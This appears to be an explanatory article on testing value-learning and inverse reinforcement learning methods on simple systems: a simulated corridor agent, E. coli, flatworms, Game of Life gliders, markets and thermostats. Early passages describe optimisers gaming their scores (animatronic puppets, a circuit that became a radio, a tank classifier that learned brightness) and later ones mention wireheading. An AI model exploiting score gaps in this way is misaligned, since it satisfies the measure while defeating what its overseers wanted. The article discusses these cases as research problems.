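# Testing value-learning methods on simple systems before complex agents

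## What value learning infers and how a test on a simple system works

Value learning is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, statements or internal workings, so that an AI system can act on it. In most of the literature the agent is a person, and the underlying concern is that an AI system acting for people needs a source for its goals. People make poor test cases, though, because there is no independent record of what a person wants to check the inferences against. Researchers can instead first test a method on systems they already understand by other means, such as a thermostat, a simulated agent in a small grid, a bacterium, or a language model they trained to have a particular preference.

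### Why infer preferences instead of writing them down

Some goals can be written in one line of code. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where a program scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs trained on that score play better than any human. Rawat and Rust also give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what the score should be.

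A programmer could still write down a rough score, but a powerful optimiser will satisfy the score and disregard whatever it leaves out. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses an early suggestion to train a simple recogniser of happy faces and voices, then build a machine that brings about as much recognised happiness as it can. Soares argues that this machine would mostly produce easily made animatronic puppets, since the score counts happy-looking objects and includes nothing about their size or moral worth. If puppets were forbidden, the machine would use the next easiest way to raise the score.

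His other example is a real experiment. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a search algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. On an abstract model of the circuit board, the algorithm would have produced an oscillator. On the physical board, it turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines, which nobody had thought to rule out.

Soares compares value learning to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write the rule for what a cat looks like, but a program can learn it from examples, and perhaps a program can learn what people value in a similar way. He adds that this would not be enough, because a machine might understand human intentions perfectly and have no motive to follow them, much as people who understand natural selection still use contraceptives. Tests of inference on simple systems address only whether a machine can learn what people value.

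A simpler alternative is to copy actions without inferring the wants behind them. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, show its weakness with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot only copies turns, it has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it has inferred what the expert wanted (fast roads, few stop signs), it can still plan a route. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps applied preference inference to 110 million trips, estimating how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved its overall route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Gillingham and colleagues could not study a reduced car tax in past Danish data because Denmark had almost never changed the tax, so they estimated what car buyers want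 and computed what they would do under other taxes.

### Reward, policy and planner in a five-cell corridor

One simple test system is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A simulated agent starts in cell 3 and steps left or right each turn. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5, which ends the walk, and no other rewards.

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Here it assigns 1 to arriving in cell 5 and 0 to everything else. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "step right in every cell". It may also give probabilities, such as "step right nine times in ten". The *planner* is the process, good or bad, that turns the agent's reward function into its policy. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write this as π = d(θ), where θ is the reward,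 d is the planner and π is the resulting policy. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest expected total reward. A planner that looks only one step ahead returns a worse policy, because it can detect the reward only from cell 4 and so rates left and right equally in cell 3.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) reverses this. The observer sees the agent's steps, knows the layout of the corridor, and has to work out the reward function. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines a skill from demonstrations and to find out what reward a "natural system" is optimising, so they already considered applying IRL to things other than people.

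IRL requires an assumption about the planner because different combinations of reward and planner can produce the same steps. If the agent walks right to cell 5, it may want cell 5 and plan well, or it may want cell 1 and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would help. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as Gammelli and colleagues note, because every policy is then equally good.

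### The usual assumption about the planner

Most work assumes that the agent picks better actions more often than worse ones, without always picking the best. The name for this is *Boltzmann rationality*. It needs one more quantity, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The probability of each action is then

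P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the agent in that state. The constant β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach perfection.

In the corridor example, each step of delay now multiplies a reward by 0.9. From cell 3, stepping right leads to the reward on the second step, so Q is 0.9. Stepping left delays the reward until the fourth step at the earliest, so Q is 0.9³ = 0.729. With β = 10, the probability of stepping right is e⁹ / (e⁹ + e^7.29), or about 0.85, so the agent goes the wrong way about one time in seven.

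*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the formula to the psychologist Luce's 1959 work and counts it among the most widely used models of imperfect choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from the assumption that a person settles for a satisfactory average reward. Of all the patterns of choice that reach that average, the formula describes the one that adds no further assumptions. Economists usually assume instead that the agent always picks the best action, but that momentary influences the observer cannot see change which action is best. (Their Q also allows for such influences in the future, so its values are slightly different.) On the economists' reading, a step left from cell 3 was the right choice at that moment, whereas it was a mistake if the noise is error. An AI would have a reason to help the agent go left only on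 the economists' reading, and the record of steps is not enough to determine which reading is correct.

The formula is convenient but does not describe people very well. It treats errors as random, whereas human errors are often systematic. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which allows for systematic errors, predicted real human behaviour far more accurately. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, add that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning either. Someone who tries several film genres before finding that they like thrillers is still learning what they like, which a fixed amount of noise in their choices does not capture.

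### The steps of a test

A test on a simple system goes as follows.

1. Choose a system that researchers can understand without the method under test.
2. Fix the *ground truth*, the answer known independently of that method. In the corridor it is "1 for reaching cell 5", because the programmer typed it in.
3. Produce evidence, here by letting the agent walk and recording its steps.
4. Run the inference on the record, with the ground truth hidden.
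5. Score the inferred answer against the ground truth.
6. Change one feature, such as the planner, the layout or the amount of evidence, and repeat.

The corridor is small enough to do the inference by hand. In this example, the method considers only two candidates, a reward in cell 5 and a reward in cell 1. It starts with a probability of 50% for each and assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The agent first steps from cell 3 to cell 4, which has probability 0.85 if the reward is in cell 5 and 0.15 if it is in cell 1, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of cell 5 from 50% to 85%. The agent then steps from cell 4 to cell 5, which has probability 0.87 if the reward is in cell 5 and 0.18 if it is in cell 1. This raises the probability of cell 5, the true reward location, to 96%.

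A common score is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the method gives to the true answer. Lower is better. In this run it falls from 0.69 before any evidence to 0.04 after two steps. If the programmer had instead put the reward in cell 1 and given the agent a planner that reverses every choice, the agent would still have walked right and the method would have reached the same conclusion, but the log loss would have risen to about 3.3. That is worse than the 0.69 from the starting odds alone, so testers compare a method's score with that baseline.

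The choice of score also decides what counts as a pass. Suppose a method infers a reward of 10 in cell 5 when the true reward is 1. The best action in every cell is still the same, so the method passes if the score compares only best actions. It fails if the score compares the two reward functions number by number. It also fails if the score compares predicted behaviour at β = 10, because an agent with ten times the reward would almost never step left.

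Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a predictor watching an agent that is still learning, assuming only that the agent's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. They prove that predicting the agent will want whatever it last did in the same state keeps the error small when the score is based on best actions, but that no method can guarantee a small error on the stricter scores. The result changes if the agent's behaviour settles into the Boltzmann pattern. Counting how often the agent takes each action then yields estimates that get close to the true values, once the predictor fixes a common baseline for them. This works because how often the agent takes a worse action indicates how much worse that action is, information that is missing if the agent never takes worse actions.

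Chan and colleagues ran all six steps at a larger size. They simulated behaviour instead of using people because an experimenter cannot assign someone a bias and has no access to the person's true reward function. Asking people for it, or inferring it, brings back the assumptions that the test was supposed to check. Their first systems were 20 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions each. The reward had three unknown numbers with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidates. They chose one as the true reward, generated behaviour from it with a planner of known type, and recorded stretches of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Then they applied Bayes' rule exactly, so that no approximation in the inference could be mistaken for an effect of the planner, and scored the result by log loss. With 64 equally likely candidates, a method that learned nothing would score 4.16.

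After that they varied the strength of one bias at a time and repeated the exercise in a gridworld and in a driving simulation. Changing the environment guards against misleading success, which Soares illustrates with an old machine-learning parable. A program learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on pictures held back from its training but failed on new ones. The tank pictures had all been taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, and the program had learned to measure brightness. Because the held-back pictures differed in the same way, testing on them did not reveal the problem.

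### Four kinds of test system, and where the answer comes from

The simplest test systems are feedback controllers. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature and acts to bring it towards a set value, so the ground truth is the setting on the dial. If engineers derived a controller by minimising a cost function, that function is the ground truth. In 1964, Kalman asked how to recover the cost function from such a controller, for linear systems with quadratic costs. Rawat and Rust describe a tradition in control theory that grew from this question and developed alongside IRL.

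For simulated agents with a planted reward, like the one in the corridor, the program specifies the true reward exactly, and the experimenter can change it at will.

Simple organisms and artefacts, such as bacteria, worms and microprocessors, exist independently of the experiment. The designers' plans for a microprocessor show what each part is for. Knowledge of an organism comes from laboratory work on its cells and behaviour.

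Trained language models are the most complex of the four. Researchers train a model to have a known preference, then try to find that preference by other means. The preference they trained is the ground truth, provided they have checked that the training worked.

Nobody designed a reward function into organisms, so even a biologist who could trace every reaction that makes a bacterium swim towards food would have none to compare with an inferred one. *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, an essay proposing that any method for aligning AI with human values should first work on a few bacteria, argues that the cell carries "frozen-in values" that approximated reproductive success in some past environments and may not do so in new ones. It therefore rejects the obvious idea that the cells want to reproduce as fast as possible, even though evolution selected for that. The biologist can still test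 the inferred reward by using it to predict how the cell will behave in conditions it has not met before, then observing the cell in those conditions.

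## The argument that a method should first work on a bacterium

*The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, a 2018 essay by the independent AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, presents an exercise. The reader puts a slide of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, under a microscope and zooms in until four or five cells are visible. The task is to satisfy the values of those particular cells, using whatever method the reader has in mind for AI. The reader plays the AI, and the reader's advantage over the cells in brainpower and resources represents a powerful AI's advantage over people.

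One of the three responses Wentworth expects is that the cells simply want to reproduce as fast as possible. He answers that the values frozen into the cell are not the same as reproductive success. This applies to people too, since nobody wants a powerful AI to maximise the number of human descendants.

Another objection is that the cells have no consistent values and only run a few fixed routines. Wentworth answers that people have no consistent values either, so a method for people must cope with inconsistency.

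A reader might also object that the cells are too simple to learn or reflect, whereas a person can think about what they want. Wentworth replies that people will probably meet the same limit when a question requires enough computation. For example, someone choosing between two detailed plans for a continent's economy cannot think through the consequences of either. He concludes that alignment means defining and then satisfying the values of things with limited computing resources and inconsistent values, and a bacterium is a very small example of such a thing.

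Unlike the test in the corridor, the exercise has no score, because the essay does not say what would count as satisfying the cells. One commenter, EulersApprentice, tried to do the exercise anyway and proposed isolating each of the cell's one to four thousand proteins and listing what each does to the chemistry inside the cell. If ten or more proteins produce the same effect, the researcher counts that effect as something the cell values. The researcher then draws a graph of which conditions cause which others. Conditions with many causes and few effects are probably ends, and those with few causes and many effects are probably means.

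EulersApprentice estimated that this would take a research team several years and pointed out that the cells would mutate faster than the team could work. The procedure also assumes that the cell's behaviour reflects its values, so it cannot detect behaviour that doesn't. It could even list waste heat among the cell's ends, because many processes in a cell release heat that mostly drifts away with little effect. A biologist would use common sense to reject that answer, but the procedure has no way to reveal the mistake.

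### Necessity, evidence and concepts

People who argue about the exercise often have different claims in mind. It helps to give them names.

- The *necessity claim* is that any sound method must work on the cell, so a method that fails there is unsound.
- The *evidence claim* is that success on the cell makes success on people more likely, and failure makes it less likely.
- The *concepts claim* is that studying simple systems helps researchers to work out what goals and values are, whether or not any method passes.

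The necessity claim is by far the strongest. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, disputed it. He thought it was the essay's point, because the title uses the word "test" and the opening suggests that any good method should also work on *E. coli*. Another commenter, Shmi, read the essay as an attempt to show people their own blind spots from outside, and Shah said he mostly agreed with this weaker version.

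The essay supports Shah's reading better, since it tells readers to run whatever method they have on the cells. Wentworth emphasizes the concepts claim more in his replies in the comments and in his later work.

### People can reflect and answer questions

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that a person, unlike a cell, can help identify their own values. Given a menu of slightly modified versions of himself, he could try to choose the one that best captures his real values, and that wiser version could then choose among still wiser ones. Christiano allowed that this process might stall or lead to a crazy result. But it cannot even begin with *E. coli*, so the difficulty of running it on a cell is little evidence of how it would go with a person.

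If he is right, the necessity claim fails for any method that relies on reflection, because such a method could be sound for people and still not apply to a cell, which cannot reflect. The evidence claim is also weaker, at least for those methods.

Wentworth conceded that *E. coli* is useless for reasoning directly about iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for building a capable and trustworthy system in stages, with a person and AI assistants together training each new assistant. But he added that researchers who lack the tools to think about the values of a single cell presumably also lack the tools to judge whether such a process converges on human values.

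This rejoinder gives up the necessity claim for reflective methods and defends the concepts claim. It relies heavily on the word "presumably". People sometimes judge a process without a theory of what it produces, as when a reader can tell that a translation has gone wrong without a theory of meaning. Christiano could say that people will also notice if a reflective process drifts away from their values. Wentworth's worry is strongest where they would not notice, because each wiser version of them approves of the next. A theory of values would help in that case, although Wentworth does not show that a theory built on cells would be the right one.

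Gordon Seidoh Worley, another commenter, doubted Christiano's starting point. He suspected that people do not really consult preferences over wiser selves, and that they apply the words "decisions" and "preferences" afterwards to whatever their brains did. If so, people and cells differ less than Christiano assumes, but a person, unlike a bacterium, can still respond to the menu.

Shah himself objected that the human situation differs from the cell's in three ways. People will know that someone has created an AI system, they will have designed it themselves, and they can answer its questions. Wentworth accepted the first two differences but disputed the third, arguing that there is a communication gap in both cases and that crossing it is the AI's job. A person might answer by typing yes or no at a prompt, and a cell by swimming up one of two channels in a microfluidic chip, a small plate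 that carries tiny amounts of fluid. Shah replied that engineers can design a way of communicating into an AI system, whereas with *E. coli* they would first have to find out how the cells "communicate".

A cell that swims up the chip's left-hand channel has made a choice, like the agent that steps right in the corridor. An observer needs some assumption about the planner to interpret that choice, and the same is true of a person's typed "yes". But a person can also answer questions about situations that do not exist yet, such as whether they would want to live in a city without cars, while the cell can respond only to the chemicals that reach it.

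Shmi objected that people's answers are mostly rationalisations. Shah agreed that the answers are unreliable but said they still contain useful information. He gave the example of inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a programmer wrote as evidence of what the programmer wanted, instead of taking it literally.

A method that relies on asking questions can fail on a bacterium because a bacterium can't answer them, a problem that doesn't arise with people. Failure on a bacterium is stronger evidence against a method that uses only behaviour or internal workings, since both bacteria and people have those.

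Charlie Steiner, who also commented on the essay, added a difference that affects these methods. People reach the same result through many different physical states. A woman on her way to work may walk, drive or take a bus, and "she wants to get to work" predicts her arrival in all three cases, while a physical description would have to follow each one separately. Steiner argued that abstract models therefore have a greater advantage over models of the underlying parts when applied to people than when applied to *E. coli*. If a chemical model of the cell predicts its behaviour well enough, a model of its wants adds less. A method could then find wants in people but not in the cell simply because the evidence for them is stronger in people.

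### Whether a cell has values at all

Other critics deny that the exercise has an answer. Vakus Drake argued in the comments on *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* that bacteria probably have no values, and that a superintelligent bacterium makes about as much sense as a superintelligent rock.

Wentworth's reply about inconsistency does not answer this objection. A person who wants both to save money and to buy a new car has conflicting values, which a method can try to weigh. If the cell has no values, there is nothing to weigh. The objection affects all three claims. A sound method could not satisfy values that don't exist, a method that reported some would be wrong, and a theory of values based on the cell would be based on the wrong kind of thing.

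Another commenter, mako yass, also argued in programming terms that a correct function that takes a system and returns its desires should return no defined result for *E. coli*, and that imagining one might lead researchers further from understanding the function. The commenter suggested starting with much simpler software agents that do have utility functions, in very simple virtual worlds. Chan and colleagues took this approach with their planted rewards, which provide the ground truth that the cells lack.

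If a cell has no values, it could still serve as a negative control, a system in which a sound method should find no goals. But someone would first have to establish that a cell has no values, and commenters on the essay disagreed about that.

Drake proposed mice, or perhaps roundworms, as a better test case, but saw a different difficulty with mice. He thought a mouse cares only about its experiences, so the best way to satisfy it would be *wireheading*, which means stimulating the brain directly to produce reward. Most people would consider it terrible for an AI to do that to them, so a method that gave the right answer for mice could be disastrous for people. Nebu replied that a more complex mind might likewise regard the best solution for human brains as a disaster. Drake's claim about mice is an inference about what an animal values, and he offered no experiment to support it.

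Another question is whose values to satisfy. Mary Chernyshenko asked whether the AI should serve each bacterium or the population of five, since their interests will differ. It could also consider the ecosystem or, at a lower level, treat the cells as only carriers for something else that matters. She asked what would stop an AI from deciding that the important things in human bodies are the gut worms, not the brains.

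This problem doesn't arise in the corridor, because the programmer decides what the agent is. With organisms, and perhaps with people, either the method has to determine what the agent is or the user has to decide. This supports the concepts claim, because researchers who work only on simulated agents could overlook that choice.

### Flatworms, gliders and well-fed worms

The argument came up again in 2022, in a discussion thread that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of dialogues about the risks of advanced AI. A participant asked people who thought alignment was achievable soon how hard it would be to first align an AI with simple organisms as a proof of concept. The participant's example was planaria, small flatworms with simple behaviour and a well-studied nervous system. The AI would have to interpret whatever the worm did as a request for something, such as food, shelter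 or entertainment. An AI that did nothing would also fail, because it would be useless to the worm.

The participant also proposed a test on something simpler than any organism, the gliders in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five lit squares that moves diagonally. The test was whether an AI could find a starting position in which the inferred values of the gliders are respected throughout the game. The participant would accept moral indifference to gliders as an answer if someone could show why the reasoning held, since the same reasoning would then apply to other organisms. But the participant would not accept an answer that said only that gliders and flatworms are too simple to have values or to communicate them, because humans might look just as inscrutable to an advanced AI.

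Shah answered with a scheme for the gliders in which the AI is trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. At each step it receives +1 if the glider moves forward and −1 if something has disrupted it. He expected the participant to object that he had picked the glider's values arbitrarily. He replied that the relevant difference was that people can supply rewards to the AI systems they train, while gliders cannot supply the rewards that would define their own values. He therefore thought mainly about alignment with humans rather than with simpler systems. He noted that his scheme did not address whether the trained system really adopts the goal behind its rewards, or whether people can judge its behaviour well enough to reward it.

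Shah's scheme would produce many undisturbed gliders, but it would not test value learning, because it infers nothing. The programmer chooses the glider's values and then checks whether the AI serves them. An equally simple scheme could reward the AI for destroying gliders, on the theory that gliders want to rest, and it would pass the same kind of check. This strengthens his objection to the necessity claim, since a method in which the subject supplies the rewards has no equivalent for a glider, which cannot give any. But a person who gives rewards also produces evidence that needs interpreting. People reward what looks good to them, which may differ from what they want, so the method still faces a form of the inference problem that the participant raised.

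Steiner was more sympathetic. After some thought, he "kind of" endorsed the idea as a demonstration, though with *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm that biologists have studied closely. He said researchers should be able to run an alignment scheme on the worm and get "a universe full of well-fed worms", without needing to stimulate the worms in strange ways. Success would be a decent sign that they had not made a serious mistake, he said, but the test would miss several problems that arise because people are more complicated and have preferences about their own preferences.

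This is a modest version of the evidence claim. A scheme that fed the worms would have avoided the gross errors, such as starving them, but it could still fail on everything that makes people harder cases than worms. Steiner's result also requires researchers to accept that they do not get a notion of values independent of interpretation. "Well-fed" is what a human observer thinks a worm wants. Drake, who thought that wireheading would suit a mouse and perhaps a roundworm, might count well-fed worms as a failure, and researchers could not settle that disagreement by consulting the worms.

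### A market that nobody can exploit and that has no single utility function

Wentworth developed the concepts claim in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions to achieve good things. Their mathematical models of the cell contain only quantities that change over time and feed back on one another, with no term for a goal or a belief. The intuitive description helps biologists understand the cell, and Wentworth wants a way to derive it from the mathematics.

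Wentworth compares this with Isaac Newton's situation. Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and could tell he had the right concepts when a simple law connected them. Wentworth is confident that people can understand mathematically anything they understand intuitively. He may be too confident, since the intuitive description could just be a convenient story, as Steiner's remark about interpretation suggests.

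His best example of a real system that corrects a theory is a financial market. The theory concerns *money pumps*. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap to something better. After three swaps they hold the fruit they started with and are three pennies poorer, and a trader can repeat this until they have nothing left. According to a family of arguments that go by the name of *coherence theorems*, a system that nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it were maximising the expected value of one *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. (Critics deny that any theorem says quite this.)

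Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so by this reasoning a market should have a utility function. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later essay, says that Wentworth's interest began with the question of what utility function the world's financial markets have. He found that, in general, they don't have one.

In the interview he describes a market whose traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares. After some trading with outsiders, they hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now exchange Apple for Google depends on how they got there, because different paths leave different traders rich. One path may lead to a rate of two for one and another to one for one.

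A simplified case with two traders shows how this happens. Ann always keeps 80% of her wealth in Apple shares and 20% in Google shares, and Ben does the opposite. At the start Ann holds 80 Apple and 20 Google shares, and Ben holds 20 Apple and 80 Google shares. The two are equally rich, and one Apple share trades for one Google share.

Now 50 Apple and 50 Google shares come in from outside. (Here they arrive as a gift, which keeps the arithmetic short. In Wentworth's version, trading shifts the wealth.) If Ann and Ben each receive half of them, they stay equally rich, and the rate stays at one for one. Suppose instead that Ann receives them all. Before she trades with Ben she holds 130 Apple and 70 Google shares, while Ben still has 20 and 80. Let *p* be the price of an Apple share, counted in Google shares. The amount that the two traders together want to keep in Apple must equal the value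 of all 150 Apple shares:

0.8(130*p* + 70) + 0.2(20*p* + 80) = 150*p*.

This gives *p* = 72/42, or about 1.7. One Apple share now trades for about 1.7 Google shares, because the trader who likes Apple has more of the wealth.

In both cases the market as a whole holds 150 shares of each kind. A single investor with a utility function over those holdings would ask for the same rate however they had acquired the shares. The market's rate differs between the two cases, so no utility function over its total holdings describes it. The rate also depends on how Ann and Ben divide the wealth, which someone who sees only the totals cannot observe.

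Even so, nobody can pump money out of this market. Ann and Ben each refuse any trade that would leave them worse off by their own preferences. If an outsider could leave them with fewer shares in total and neither of them worse off, they could have done better from the start by dividing their original shares the same way and keeping the extra. But they had already made every trade with each other that would benefit both, so no such improvement was possible.

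An inverse reinforcement learning method normally infers one reward function from one agent's behaviour. Applied to this market's total holdings, it could infer a strong preference for Apple after one history and an even preference after the other, although neither trader had changed what they wanted. It could make the same mistake about a cell or a person whose behaviour comes from several drives that vary in influence over time. Whether cells or people work like this is an empirical question.

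Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked whether a very powerful AI might be closer to an ideal agent than to *E. coli*, in which case researchers could study the ideal directly. Wentworth answered that the ideal is a limiting case which real agents approach to different degrees, people more closely than bacteria and bacteria more closely than rocks. But researchers need an intuition for how the ideal works before they can write the mathematics, and he thinks they get it by looking at real agents. If real agents do not match the mathematics, as with the market, that strongly suggests the mathematics is wrong.

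*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents a reply through two characters, J and N. J argues that competition gives systems that control valuable resources a reason to become impossible to pump, but no similarly strong reason to avoid preferences that depend on their history. N answers that they do have a reason, because systems with such preferences pass up gains. Suppose one deal would leave Ann worse off by 1 and Ben better off by 3, by each trader's own measure, and a later deal would leave Ben worse off by 1 and Ann better off by 3. Ann refuses the first and Ben refuses the second, though each would have gained 2 if they had accepted both. N expects very capable AI systems not to pass up gains like these.

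Wentworth later changed his mind on this point. Traders who can make binding agreements could accept both deals and settle up over time, so they have a reason to remove the gaps in their joint preferences and act more like a single agent with one utility function. The original market still shows that a system without a single utility function can be impossible to exploit. But researchers can infer less about advanced AI from that market, since Ann and Ben refused the two deals only because they couldn't make a binding agreement.

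## What can be read from a thermostat or a linear controller

A thermostat has so few parts that an observer can write down everything its behaviour depends on and calculate which preferences fit. Any remaining ambiguity cannot come from noise or a poor algorithm. These preferences belong to the designer, who chose the heating rule by minimising a cost function. Whether the thermostat has goals of its own is a separate question.

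### From the heating rule back to the cost

Let x be the room's deviation from the set point in degrees, so that x = −4 means four degrees too cold. At each step the thermostat adds an amount of heat u, and the deviation becomes

x′ = ax + bu.

Here a is the share of a deviation that persists without heating, and b is the number of degrees that one unit of heat adds. The thermostat follows the rule u = −kx, where the *gain* k measures how strongly it reacts and a negative u means cooling. The designer chose k to minimise the sum of qx² + ru² over all future steps, where q is the weight on discomfort and r the weight on energy. The observer knows a, b and k and wants to find q. Doubling both q and r leaves k unchanged, so the observer can infer only their ratio and may as well set r = 1.

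If a = b = 1 and the observer measures k = 0.5, a room that is four degrees too cold receives two units of heat, then one, then a half.

Let px² be the total cost still to come from a deviation x under the best possible rule. Adding heat u costs u² now and leaves p(x + u)² to come. The sum of the two is smallest at u = −px/(1 + p), so k = p/(1 + p), and a gain of 0.5 means that p = 1. The total cost also has to equal the cost of this step plus the cost of everything after it, which gives

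p = q + k² + p(1 − k)².

Substituting the numbers gives 1 = q + 0.25 + 0.25, so q = 0.5. The designer gave a squared degree of discomfort half the weight of a squared unit of heat. For a general gain k, the same steps give q = k²/(1 − k).

Control engineers call this *inverse optimal control*. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem as finding all the costs for which a given rule is optimal. He assumed that the system and the rule are linear, that they and the cost weights stay constant over time, that there is only one control, and that the observer can measure every state variable.

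### A rule that no cost of this form explains

The formula gives q = 0.01 for a gain of 0.1 and q = 8.1 for a gain of 0.9. As the gain k approaches 1, q grows without limit, because only a designer who gave energy no weight would remove the whole deviation in one step.

A thermostat with a gain of 1.2 still works. A room five degrees too cold becomes one degree too warm, then 0.2 degrees too cold, and the deviation soon dies away. But the formula gives q = 1.44/(−0.2) = −7.2, a negative weight that would reward discomfort, and a designer minimizing that cost would do better to drive the room away from the set point. No positive weight makes this gain optimal either, because five units of heat would have brought the room exactly to the set point, whereas the thermostat uses six and then has a new deviation to correct.

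*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) treats whether any suitable cost exists as a separate sub-problem. A method that skips this question will still return a cost even when no suitable one exists. If the method considers only costs with positive weights, its best fit to a gain of 1.2 is a gain as close to 1 as possible. It would then report that the designer cared enormously about temperature, when the designer had merely set the gain too high.

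The answer also depends on whether the heater acts in steps or continuously. To find a controller's *return difference*, an engineer cuts the feedback loop at one point, sends in an oscillating signal, and subtracts what comes back from what went in. Kalman's central theorem is that a stable rule is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when this difference is at least as large as the original signal at every frequency. A thermostat that adjusts its heating continuously meets the condition at any positive gain, because its heating tapers off as the room nears the set point and the temperature never overshoots. For that thermostat, a gain of 1.2 is optimal with q = 1.44. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems*, a short letter, gives a criterion for systems that act in steps and discusses how they differ from continuous ones.

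A wider class of costs can explain the stepwise thermostat too. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear rule is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include a product of state and control. For the gain of 1.2, one such cost is (u + 1.2x)², which is zero whenever the thermostat follows its rule and positive otherwise. This cost expresses a preference for following the rule, and an observer could write an equivalent one for any rule. Finding a cost that fits is therefore less informative when a method allows more costs.

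### Beliefs and foresight that look like preferences

So far the observer has assumed the designer knew how strong the heater was. Suppose instead the designer believed b was 0.5, so that a unit of heat adds only half a degree. With a = r = 1, the same calculation gives q = k²/(1 − bk). A gain of 0.5 now implies q = 0.25/0.75, or one third. This designer expected the rule to remove only a quarter of the deviation at each step and accepted that.

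A designer with q = 0.5 and the right figure for the heater therefore builds the same thermostat as a designer with q = 1/3 and the wrong figure, and nobody can tell from any record of its behaviour which of them built it. The same problem arises in other systems. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (2021) mentions research on brain-computer interfaces that allows for users who do not know how the device responds to them.

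Foresight has a similar effect. The calculation assumed a designer who adds up costs over the whole future. A designer who looks only one step ahead, weighing heat now against discomfort at the next step, would choose a gain of 0.5 if q = 1. A designer who looks two steps ahead would choose the same gain if q were about 0.62. As in the corridor, the observer has to know the planner to choose between these values.

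### Where the room comes to rest

A controller can settle away from its set point, so its resting state is not a reliable guide to its goal. Suppose a thermostat has a set point of 20 degrees and a gain of 0.5, and the room loses one degree per step through a draughty window. The deviation from the set point then follows x′ = x − 0.5x − 1, which stops changing at x = −2. The room settles at 18 degrees, where the thermostat adds one degree of heat per step, matching the loss. If the loss doubled, the room would settle at 16. An observer who took the resting temperature as the goal would wrongly conclude that the goal had changed from 18 to 16 degrees, although the set point was 20 throughout.

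The gap between 18 and 20 degrees exists because the rule produces heat only in response to a deviation. It isn't a compromise between comfort and fuel, since holding the room at 20 also takes one unit of heat per step in this model. A real room loses more heat as the difference from the outside temperature grows, so keeping it at 18 would save some fuel.

An observer who knows the thermostat's rule can recover the set point, which is the temperature at which the thermostat adds no heat. But a room that stays at 18 degrees gives the observer only one point on the line relating heat to temperature. A set point of 20 with a gain of 0.5 fits that point, and so do a set point of 19 with a gain of 1 and a set point of 22 with a gain of 0.25. More readings at 18 degrees would not distinguish them. If someone opens the window further and the heat loss doubles, the room settles at 16, 17 or 14 degrees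 respectively, and the observer can tell the three apart.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) proves the general version for controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first action and then plan again. For a controller with one measured variable, two different states determine the whole line. With two variables, the observer needs three states that do not lie on a line. A new observation adds information only if it lies outside the point, line or plane that the earlier ones span.

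Even the complete line does not always reveal what the designer wanted. Suppose one designer likes a room warmer than the nominal set point, and so subtracts a fixed amount from the cost for every extra degree. Another has prepaid for gas and subtracts a fixed amount for every unit burned. If both controllers plan one step ahead, the two subsidies shift the heating line upwards in the same way, and only their sum affects it. Jin and colleagues show that no amount of data can separate such terms when both are unknown. They also show that, if the other weights are known, a single observation is enough to predict the controller's action in every state. An observer can therefore predict this thermostat perfectly without knowing whether its designer likes warmth or wants to use up gas.

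### A thermostat that adds up its errors

A better thermostat removes the two-degree gap by keeping a running total of past deviations. If x₁ is the room's current deviation and x₂ is the running total, the next total is x₂′ = x₂ + x₁. If the room stays too cold, the total keeps falling and the heating keeps rising until the room is back at the set point.

Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, give an example with just these equations, although they present it as matrices without mentioning a thermostat. One cost that fits is x₂² + u², which gives no direct weight to the current temperature. The best rule under this cost is about u = −1.25x₁ − 0.48x₂. Another cost is

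½x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + u²,

which does give weight to the current temperature, and it leads to exactly the same rule.

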